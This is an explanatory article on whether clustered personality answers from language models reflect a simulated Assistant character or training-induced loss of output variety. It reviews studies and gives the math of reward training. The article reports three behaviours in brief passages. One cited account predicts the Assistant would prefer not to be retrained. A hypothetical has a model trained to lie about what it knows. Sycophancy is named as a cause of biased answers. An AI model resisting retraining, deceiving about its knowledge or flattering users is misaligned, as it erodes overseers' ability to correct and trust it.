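# Simulated character or narrowed output: how to read tightly clustered answers from language models

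## Why can the same cluster of answers be read in two ways?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text partly at random, so asking the same question twice usually produces differently worded replies. Yet when researchers ask one model about its traits and opinions many times, or ask models from several companies the same questions, the replies are often so similar that they seem to describe a single personality. Whether they actually do is disputed.

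In a typical case, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-statement questionnaire that psychologists use to measure five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Each chatbot completed it 30 times per language, and according to Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*, the self-descriptions were generally stable and flattering. Nobody told the chatbots what sort of respondent to be, yet the 30 forms from such a chatbot in one language look as if the same calm, agreeable, open-minded person had filled them in.

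On the *character reading*, the model has learned to write the lines of a particular sort of character, and the answers agree because the same character gives them each time. On the *compression reading*, the answers agree because training has made the model's output less varied on most subjects, including personality. When a model picks 7 nearly every time somebody asks for a number between 1 and 10, its output has narrowed to one option, which doesn't reveal anyone's temperament. The model may pick "agree" on a five-point scale for the same reason.

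Under the character reading, the model shifts probability towards one of many possible speakers, while under the compression reading it makes already likely answers more likely and the rest less likely. Both could happen at once. The thirty forms would look much the same either way, so we can't tell from them which is happening.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. This is called next-token prediction. A program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

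The person running the model can make its answers more or less varied by setting a number called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model must reply with a number from 1 to 5 to the statement "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others", which the test framework *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) takes from an older Big Five questionnaire. The model gives 60% to "4", 32% to "5" and 8% to "3". At a temperature of 1, the program draws answers in those proportions. At 0.5 they become about 77%, 22% and 1%, and at 2 they become 48%, 35% and 17%. Many experiments also set top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "3" would never come up. Some of the clustering can therefore come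 from the settings, which is one reason to vary them, as Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou did in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) when they gave six models the questionnaire at different temperatures.

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pre-training, developers show the network the beginning of a book, a news article or a forum thread and adjust it until it predicts the continuation well. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a *base model*. Most of the text it learns from was written by particular people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next comment in a web discussion requires simulating the people in it, with their goals, personalities and writing styles. A *persona* here is the speaker whose traits a text expresses, and a base model has no fixed persona.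 For example, if the text so far is a gloomy teenager's diary, the model is likely to continue it in a gloomy tone.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists what it may include: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from curated example conversations; reinforcement learning, in which a second model trained on human feedback scores the replies; and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Unless told otherwise, the chat model replies as a helpful and honest AI that follows instructions. This default persona is called the *Assistant*.

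Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, distinguish the Assistant from the network. The network computes probabilities, and the Assistant is much like a character in a story the network generates. In their view, a "4" on the questionnaire is the network's prediction of what the Assistant would answer. A supporter of the compression reading can accept this whole account of training and still doubt that the Assistant's personality explains why the answers on the thirty forms are so similar.

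### From answers to data points

The model receives the questionnaire as ordinary text. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, for example, the experimenters present 44 statements one at a time and ask for a number from 1 to 5. If the reply contains anything else, they ask again until they get a valid number. They repeat the whole measurement because a single run might be a fluke of sampling.

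Scoring then reduces the answers to five scores, one for each trait. The Big Five Inventory-2 has 12 statements for each trait, and the trait score is the average of the 12 answers (*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits*, 2025). Agreeing with some statements counts against the trait, as agreeing that one finds fault with others does for agreeableness, so the scorer reverses those answers before averaging. Researchers can instead keep every answer, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They treat each completed 44-item form as a point in a space of 44 dimensions, one for each item. A cluster is a set of such points lying close together.

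It matters whether we compare scores or single answers, because averaging can make a profile look very steady even when the answers behind it vary a fair amount. If all twelve answers on a trait independently follow the 60/32/8 split above, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.59 points, while the average of twelve has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Nearly all of thirty runs would then have averages between 3.9 and 4.6. This steadiness comes from the averaging, so it favours neither reading.

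An open question, such as a request to describe oneself or to write a metaphor about time, has no rating scale, so the usual way to compare replies is with embeddings. A separate network turns each reply into a long list of numbers, and is built to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and averaged the similarity over all pairs of replies to a request. But two replies to one prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they will score as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore also had a language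 model label what each metaphor compared time to, and counted the labels.

### A character and a mental model of one

The character reading has two forms. A network may enact a character, producing text that expresses one speaker's traits across questions. Or it may use a *mental model*, a stored picture of what an AI, or a certain kind of person, is like. A novelist who has read many country-house mysteries can describe a butler in detail without speaking as one. Similarly, a network can describe how a typical AI assistant would fill in a questionnaire while writing in the voice of a critic or a historian. The essay *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* makes a related distinction between the character a model plays and a deeper predictive layer that also covers everything else in the scene, from how politicians talk to what a computer terminal prints.

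A network might give a 5 to a statement about being relaxed and handling stress well for either of two reasons. It may be enacting a calm Assistant, in which case it should also stay calm when a user starts shouting. Or it may only be drawing on a picture of helpful AIs as calm, learned from its training text, and its own replies to the shouting user may still be flustered. The second reading more easily explains why models from different companies agree, because their training text overlaps and a growing part of it describes earlier chatbots.

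Neither form implies that the model experiences anything. *On the functional self of LLMs* goes further than most writing on the subject by asking whether models acquire a lasting character of their own beneath the Assistant, with stable values and preferences. But it states explicitly that this question is not about consciousness, and that the answer could be yes or no whether or not a model is conscious.

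### Three kinds of clustering

Researchers speak of clustered or homogeneous answers in at least three situations, and evidence about one of them often passes for evidence about another.

The thirty forms are an example of the simplest kind, in which one model answers the same prompt many times. Jiang and colleagues call similarity among such answers intra-model repetition. It is hardly suspicious in a personality questionnaire, because a person who retook the test would probably also give similar answers. Similar answers are odder when the prompt asks for a metaphor, since even someone with a very settled character knows more than one.

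Other experiments keep the model the same and change the prompt. Xiao and colleagues built more than a thousand personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, political leaning and hobbies, and had models answer as each one. They use the term "persona collapse" for a simulated population that bunches together when it should spread out. A tight cluster here can't be an accurate simulation of one character, because the experimenters asked for many. The Assistant character may be showing through every persona, which would fit the character reading, or the model's answers may have narrowed regardless of who is supposed to be speaking.

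Different models also give similar answers to one another, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. The cause must be something the models share. Either a shared picture of what an AI is like or similar post-training would be enough. Jiang and colleagues also mention shared data pipelines and training text written by other models, but note that companies disclose too little about their training for anyone to be sure. Repetition within each model does not imply agreement between models. Two models could each give the same profile thirty times out of thirty, with one profile meek and the other combative.

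### What depends on the answer

People already use personality scores both to compare language models and in arguments about governance, as Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues note in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026). How far anyone should rely on these scores depends a good deal on which reading is right.

If a character produced the thirty forms, a high agreeableness score ought to carry over to situations the questionnaire never mentions, such as a negotiation or a quarrel between two users. Marks and colleagues argue that their model supports this kind of prediction. For example, knowing that the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, one can predict that it would also rather not be retrained to comply with them. If narrowed output produced the forms, the score describes how the model fills in forms and is little guide to anything else. But raters who reward friendly replies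 in post-training may make a model friendly both in conversation and on questionnaires, with no character linking the two. A successful prediction is therefore stronger evidence of a character the further the new situation is from anything in training.

The readings also differ on what happens when a developer changes a single trait. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give each reply that training rewards, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character overall. Training a model to be curt might therefore also make it less patient and less generous, since those traits tend to go with curtness in the people it learned from. The compression reading gives no such reason to expect changes in other traits, except those the training examples happened to involve. Relationships between traits also matter to psychologists who hope to use models as stand-ins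 for human respondents. Carpi and De Vincenzo argue in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (2026) that plausible scores are not enough for this purpose, because the variability of the scores and the relationships between traits must also match those found in people.

One way to get evidence beyond the thirty forms is to ask the chat model's base model the same questions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) makes this comparison for opinion questions, using matched pairs of base and post-trained models. If the base model's answers scatter and the chat model's do not, post-training caused the narrowing, but it may have done so either by settling the model on a character or by reducing variety in its output generally.

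The other is a human control, in which people take the same test under the same procedure. For example, Sophie Körner and colleagues in Mainz gave 70 people and seven chatbots the same questionnaires and the same requests to describe themselves, as Nautilus reports in *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). Schaeffer and colleagues describe homogeneity as a comparative property, and without human answers to compare with the thirty forms, nobody can tell whether the forms are unusually alike.

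## How tightly do language models' answers cluster?

### One model, many runs

A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* collected the thirty forms per language from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Some scores hardly changed with the language. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81. But Gemini came out more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin than in English.

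Scores near the top of the scale leave little room for variation. A respondent who gives the highest answer to nine of the twelve open-mindedness statements and the second-highest to the other three averages 4.75 out of 5, and can score at most a quarter of a point higher on a later attempt. Part of the consistency on such a trait comes from the scale's upper limit, so traits with averages near the middle of the scale are a better test of how tightly answers cluster.

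*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* includes personality scores for both language models and people. Three OpenAI models each completed the 44-statement Big Five Inventory 20 times, and the human scores come from an earlier survey. The table gives the mean score for each trait, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
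|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

The models' scores across runs spread between an eighth and a little under half as widely as the human scores, depending on the model and the trait. Scores bunching at the end of the scale can't explain all of this, because the gap is just as clear for extraversion, where the models average close to the midpoint. But the human spread comes from many people who each took the test once, while each model's spread comes from a single respondent taking it 20 times. The results are a good reason not to use one model as a stand-in for a population,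 but they don't show whether a model is any steadier than a single person.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.7, which narrows the answers a little by itself. When the experimenters varied the temperature and the amount of reasoning, the spread changed but the averages stayed about the same. A higher temperature seems to scatter the runs more widely around the same profile.

The Mainz researchers, who gave seven chatbots and 70 people the same questionnaires, retested the chatbots a day later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, a newspaper report in Arabic, puts the correlation between the two sets of Big Five scores at 0.88, which the researchers consider comparable to the usual figures for people. A correlation only measures whether high scores stay high and low ones stay low, so it doesn't show how far each score drifted. Not every model has been so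 consistent. When Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) tested seven models at two points in time for *Personality testing of large language models*, the answers from Llama 3 and GPT-4o matched their earlier ones more closely than GPT-4's did.

Open-ended requests should be the harder test of narrowness, since they have no five-point scale to push answers together. Jiang and colleagues found that in 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired replies to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They then raised the temperature to 2 and switched to min-p sampling, which keeps text readable at high temperatures by discarding tokens much less likely than the most likely one. With these settings, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

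Interpreting that result requires knowing how similar two replies with different ideas would score. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this in Jiang's data by pairing replies to the same request that made different points, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief." These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang's pairs therefore exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

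### Different models, same question

Studies that give language models personality questionnaires seem to contradict each other. *AI Psychometrics*, from 2024, calls the Big Five profiles of six English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous". *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles* gave four models two personality tests 15 times each and concluded that their profiles were distinct. On one of the tests, a questionnaire for Jungian personality types, variation within models was only 13% of the total variation (measured by Wilks' lambda), so most of the variation was between models. The review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* treats reproducible differences between models as the field's most robust finding.

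"Homogeneous" and "distinct" can both be right, because these studies judge the differences between models by different standards. The less each model's scores vary between runs, the easier it is to tell two models apart. In the table above, the openness scores of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5 differ by 0.11, which is nearly as large as the standard deviation of GPT-3.5-turbo's runs, so a statistical test could easily separate them with enough runs. Yet 0.11 is only a sixth of the standard deviation among people, and most of us would consider two people who differed by that much equally open-minded. Some differences are large even by the human standard. GPT-5 scores 0.57 above GPT-4o on conscientiousness, which is more than three-quarters of the standard deviation among people.

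Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the models in the Mainz study differed more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in the traits raters inferred from their free-form self-descriptions. A questionnaire may therefore make models look more varied than their prose does.

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from prose. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the 1,250 replies in two dimensions. They saw a large clump around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the second clump. In 2,150 replies from 43 of Jiang's models, they found the river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. Replies from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used the river 81% of the time, and the rest were scattered among metaphors such as sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles.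 This is arguably a stronger case of agreement than two clumps would be. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the river has long been a popular metaphor among people too, used as far back as Heraclitus. The models' preference for it may therefore reflect a loss of variety, or it may reflect accurate learning of what people say.

Jiang and colleagues found that, across all 100 requests, the average similarity between two different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Schaeffer and colleagues got about 0.71 for replies with different ideas, so some pairs' replies may have little in common beyond the shared topic and format. Other pairs' replies clearly have more in common. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, built by companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and both opened advertisements for a phone case with "Elevate your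 iPhone with our".

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar replies to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 replies would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would be represented if the models were interchangeable. The models' replies therefore overlap, but the models are some way from being interchangeable.

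*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to personality and includes human answers for comparison. The researchers used a survey that psychologists had earlier given to 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. They told six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile. In each prompt, they asked how strongly this person would express one of 12 emotions in one of four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. They sampled every prompt 190 times, for a total of 164,160 answers.

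They measured the spread with an effective number of answer categories, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall on point i of the scale. It equals 6 when all six points are equally common and 1 when every answer is the same. A model that splits its answers 60/32/8 over three points scores about 2.4. For the American persona, the models averaged 2.8 and people 4.9. For the Mexican and Chilean personas, the models averaged 3.3 and 3.2, and people 5.3 in both cases. As with the Big Five scores, the problem is that the human answers come from hundreds of individuals, while a model might reasonably treat "a European American" as one person with settled reactions.

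Averaged over pairs, the models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another and at only 0.47 with people's. So the models share something that the human respondents don't. Part of it is a mistake that all six models made. European Americans in the original survey expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that tie people together, such as friendliness and guilt, but the models' American personas did the reverse.

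Narrowing alone would not produce this if the models had started from an accurate picture of the human answers, because it makes the most common answers more common without changing which answers those are. Something must also have tilted the answers towards warmth. On the character reading, it may be a friendly Assistant showing through the assigned persona. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest a link with sycophancy and with preference training that rewards a positive tone, which would not require a character. Raising the sampling temperature did not remove the tilt. At the highest temperature that still gave coherent text, most of the models used no more of the scale than before. Qwen 3 32B used more of it, but its answers moved further from the human pattern.

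### A hidden choice between two traits

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, inferred models' preferences from how the models write rather than by asking them about themselves. They adapted the procedure from earlier work on character training. An instruction placed before the conversation names two traits, such as "poetic" and "methodical", drawn at random from a list of 144, and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then writes a single reply, and a second language model judges from that reply which trait the first model chose.

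Each model went through this 10,256 times, close to the 10,296 possible pairs, so each trait took part in about 142 contests on average. The judge was the base version of GLM-4.5 Air, which the researchers preferred because they expected a model without post-training to be less biased.

They turned the verdicts into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The trait that the judge recognises gains points and the other loses them, with a larger exchange if the recognised trait had the lower score. A score of 1000 is neutral. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The researchers classed some traits as creative, including "poetic", "artistic" and "playful". For GPT-5.1, these averaged 757, a score at which a trait would beat a neutral one about one time in five.

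The study tested nine models from nine developers, all current in early 2026 and most of them smaller versions chosen to save money. The researchers ranked the 144 traits for each model and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over all 36 pairs of models was 0.763. It was lowest between Qwen 3 and Trinity-Mini, at 0.636, and highest between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, at 0.906. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were among the bottom 15 traits for every model, while "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" ranked high for all nine. "Structured" ranked first for six of them.

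Agreement was strongest at the top of the list and weakest in the middle. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each trait's nine ranks. This averaged about 9 places for the traits at the top, 16 for those at the bottom and 22.5 for those ranked 51st to 100th. "Poetic" and "playful" belong to the middle group, with standard deviations of 37 and 31. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the middle of the list is where models have distinct personalities.

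That pattern is partly a result of how averages work. A trait can have an average rank near 1 only if almost every model puts it near the top, but an average of 72 can come from nine models that agree or from models that place it at opposite ends. The middle ranks would therefore show more disagreement in almost any data of this kind. Nine random orderings would give a standard deviation of about 42. Compared with that, the models agree a fair amount even in the middle of the list, though hardly at all about "poetic".

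A model's higher scores on creative traits may reflect inconsistent choices rather than a preference for creativity. Models that scored higher on these traits, such as Grok 4 Fast and Ministral, also had scores bunched around 1000, and Krishna and colleagues read this as a more neutral identity. But a model that chose between the two traits at random would also score near 1000 on everything. Its creative traits would then score well above GPT-5.1's 757 even if it had no preference for poetry. To tell a creative model from an inconsistent one, we would need to offer it the same pair many times and see how often it made the same choice.

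The result could reflect either a shared character or compression. Models from nine developers showed the same preference in their writing, which is stronger evidence of a shared character than questionnaire answers would be. But if post-training has made tidy, step-by-step prose by far the most likely output, a model will produce it whenever one of the two traits permits, and the judge will record another win for "structured". Testing base models would help distinguish the two explanations, but the only base model in the experiment was the judge.

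No people took the test either. Most people told to answer a stranger's question in either a "foolish" or a "precise" manner would presumably choose "precise", so some agreement at both ends of the list may reflect what the words mean. A correlation of 0.763 among models would be unremarkable if 50 people's rankings correlated at 0.7, but striking if they correlated at 0.3.

A single judge, GLM-4.5 Air, scored every reply. If it counts any reply with numbered points as structured, and misses poetic touches unless they come in verse, it would make the same mistakes about all nine models, and the nine rankings would resemble one another more than the models do. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased. They have published the replies, so a second judge from another developer could score them, which would give some idea of how much this matters.

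### Why separately built models might agree

Krishna and colleagues call the agreement between models overdetermined, meaning it has more than enough causes to explain it. Companies train on similar text, hire raters from overlapping pools and train their models to follow similar safety rules. Jiang and colleagues also cite training on text written by other models. The companies are also selling much the same product, a patient, well-organised and inoffensive helper.

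Overlapping training text would make models agree even before post-training. The river metaphor fits this explanation well, since it appears in any large collection of English prose. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the Mexican and Chilean personas came closer to the human answers when the prompts were in English instead of Spanish, and they suspect that the models learned more about Latin America from English text than from Spanish text. This suggests that the mix of training text affects the answers, but not that it makes different models agree.

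The evidence that synthetic data causes the overlap is mostly suggestive. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o might share advertising phrases because one was trained on the other's output, or because both were trained on the same advertisements. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, but both come from Alibaba and probably share much of their training.

Jiang and colleagues tested part of a possible explanation for the clustering. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people assessing each reply or pair of replies, and the 25 often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Reward models, the networks that score replies during reinforcement learning, matched the average human rating less well when people thought the replies about equally good. A reward model that scores one reply well above another when people rate them equally will push a chat model towards that reply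 at the expense of other acceptable ones. If several companies' reward models favour the same replies, their chat models should converge, but Jiang and colleagues did not train any models to test this.

None of these studies changed one cause while holding the others fixed. The closest to a test is Krishna and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5.1. The two very likely share a base model, in which case the differences between them come from later training. "Patient" rose from 79th place to 17th, and "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.831, compared with 0.906 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.1's ranking was therefore closer to that of a competitor's model from the same period than to that of an older model from its own company. If the two OpenAI models do share a base, common pre-training text can't be the main reason for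 this. It is more likely that OpenAI and Anthropic had come to reward similar behaviour, which they could have done by training the same character into both models or by rewarding the same tidy style.

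## How could a simulated character or a loss of variety each produce the cluster?

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic rewarded the same character or the same tidy style, the training changed the probabilities that a base model gives to possible answers. We write p(y) for the probability that a base model gives answer y to some prompt, where y can be a single rating, a completed questionnaire or a paragraph of prose. Post-training replaces p with a new distribution, q. The character reading and the compression reading are two accounts of how post-training turns p into q. If we write them as formulas, we can calculate how each would change a set of questionnaire answers.

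### One speaker from a blend

A prompt seldom settles who is writing. A base model that has to continue "I think people who talk in the cinema" must allow for both a tolerant writer and an irritable one. For this reason Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a persona mixture. It behaves as if it first drew a speaker at random and then drew something that this speaker would write. With a limited number of speakers, the formula is

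p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … = Σ wₖpₖ(y)

Here pₖ(y) is the probability that speaker k gives answer y, and the weight wₖ is the probability that speaker k is writing. The weights add up to one and depend on the prompt. A few lines of a gloomy diary raise the weights of gloomy speakers. A short description, such as an age and an occupation, fits many people, so two runs that both describe a 40-year-old nurse may give her different hobbies and opinions. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, since each run has picked a different nurse. They recommend a long life story to keep the model to one person.

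The argument that base models blend speakers starts from their training. A model trained perfectly on representative text would have the same distribution as human writing, including its blend of speakers. Real models fall short of this ideal, and being able to describe a model's distribution as a blend is weak evidence of characters, because any distribution can be written as a blend in many ways. If a base model agrees with a statement 42% of the time, it may be blending an agreeable speaker with a reluctant one, or it may contain only lukewarm speakers who each agree 42% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires several answers. If the model is blending agreeable and reluctant speakers, a form that begins with "agree" is more likely to continue with "agree", because the first answer is a clue to who is filling it in.

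If the cluster comes from a simulated character, post-training has moved nearly all the weight to one speaker, so q is close to that speaker's pₖ and the answers vary only as much as that speaker's own answers do. Kang and colleagues describe instruction tuning similarly. Developers want a consistent voice, so training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the prompt.

### How training could select the Assistant

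The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, describes how the weights might change. They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If training reinforces reply y to prompt x, weight shifts toward the speakers who were more likely to give that reply. By Bayes' rule, speaker k's new weight is proportional to its old weight times pₖ(y | x), the probability that speaker k would give reply y to prompt x.

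An invented example shows how fast this could work. Suppose a base model blends two speakers. Speaker A has a weight of 0.2 and agrees with any questionnaire statement with probability 0.9, while B has a weight of 0.8 and agrees with probability 0.3. If training follows Bayes' rule, each example in which the approved answer is "agree" triples the odds of A against B, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. A's weight is 0.87 after three such examples and 0.98 after five. Training of this kind could make the model answer mostly as a speaker it seldom produced before, with all of that speaker's other habits. Real fine-tuning adjusts billions of numbers in small steps and follows Bayes' rule only loosely, if at all.

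According to Marks and colleagues, training leaves a distribution over similar Assistants rather than exactly one, and the conversation can shift that distribution further. A model also doesn't always stay in character. For example, a chat model that has to repeat the word "company" many times may eventually start producing text that resembles its training documents. The persona selection model therefore predicts a tight cluster with some spread, and occasional answers outside it.

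Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus and nostalgebraist. In 2022, janus described a base model as a simulator. Like a law of physics, it determines how a scene unfolds but has no stake in the outcome, so it can produce two characters with opposite goals in one story. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) pointed out that when developers made the first assistants, the training text contained no such character to simulate. The developers' instructions made the assistant helpful and harmless but left most of its personality open, and later models could fill the gaps from what people had written about earlier chatbots.

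If *the void* is right, a model's answers should cluster more tightly on the traits that developers specified than on others. GPT-5's scores in the last section partly fit this. Its runs varied less than half as much on conscientiousness, which any developer wants in an assistant, as on extraversion, which few developers have reason to care about. But the upper limit of the scale also left the conscientiousness scores less room to vary, and GPT-3.5-turbo varied about equally on both traits.

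Post-training must do more than select which character plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to choose, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, which it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the experiment, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, whereas its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The result is part of the user's message, so changing which character plays the Assistant should not affect it. One explanation that Marks and colleagues consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into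 everything the model writes.

### Rivals to a single selected speaker

A model could also switch between speakers in a fixed pattern. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Similarly, one speaker might answer a questionnaire's items about kindness and another its items about tidiness. The thirty forms would then match perfectly without describing any single speaker.

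*On the functional self of LLMs* asks whether a model has a lasting character beneath the Assistant, and distinguishes three possibilities. The model may have a character that differs from the Assistant, it may have taken on the Assistant so fully that the two are the same, or it may have no lasting character and the Assistant is only the persona it uses most. All three would produce thirty similar forms in an ordinary chat, but they should lead to different answers once the format changes. The essay gives some hints that answers do change. Models describe their goals and values differently in formats that preference training did not cover. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other at length, the conversation tends to drift into spiritual bliss, which is not what one would expect of two helpful assistants.

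These hints could appear without a deeper character, because an unfamiliar format might also change the answers by giving some weight back to the other speakers in the blend. As a better test, the essay suggests measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to remove each trait. If the hardest traits to remove are not the ones that developers trained into the Assistant, something other than that training is maintaining them.

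### What reward training does to a distribution

The usual mathematical case for compression starts from reinforcement learning on human preferences. A reward model gives each reply a score, r(y), and training looks for the distribution q with the highest average score. Left at that, the model might drift into gibberish that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution. For the moment, let the base model's p be that reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[q(y)/p(y)] over the new model's replies, which is zero when q and p are identical. A number β sets the price of moving away. Training then maximises

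Σ q(y)·r(y) − β Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/p(y)]

The probabilities in q must add up to one, so we add a term λ(Σ q(y) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

r(y) − β·log[q(y)/p(y)] − β + λ = 0

Only the first two terms depend on the reply. It follows that log[q(y)/p(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

q(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives this proof and adds that no other distribution does equally well, because the objective is strictly concave. Training algorithms used in practice only approximate this optimum.

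If every reply gets the same score, the formula returns the base model unchanged. Narrowing has to come from differences in reward, and a small β magnifies them. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the replies with the highest score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. So it matters that the reward models Jiang and colleagues tested did worst on replies that people considered about equally good.

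Narrowing can occur even when the reward model matches people's preferences exactly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyzes a case with two replies. When β is 1, the trained model's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward model implies. If the base model produces one reply 80% of the time and raters prefer that reply 60 to 40, the trained model produces it about 86% of the time, a narrower split than either. If the raters are evenly split, the trained model stays at 80% and doesn't move toward their even split.

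The same formula covers selecting a character. Suppose the reward for a reply is β·log[p_A(y)/p(y)], which is high for replies more typical of speaker A than of the blend as a whole. Substituting this into the formula gives q(y) = p_A(y), which is exactly speaker A's distribution of replies. Reward training can therefore pick out a character or merely narrow the output, depending on which replies the reward model scores highly.

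### When raters prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text whatever else they are judging. They call this typicality bias, and they cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. As a measure of how familiar a reply is, they use the log-probability that a base model gives it, and they write the reward as

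r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log p(y)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the reply and α is the strength of the bias. (They include a noise term as well, which cancels out.) Since exp[(α/β)·log p(y)] is the same as p(y) to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally useful replies, relative probabilities depend only on the power of p. If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, which sharpens the distribution. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities of a one-token rating change exactly as they would if the temperature fell from 1 to 0.5.

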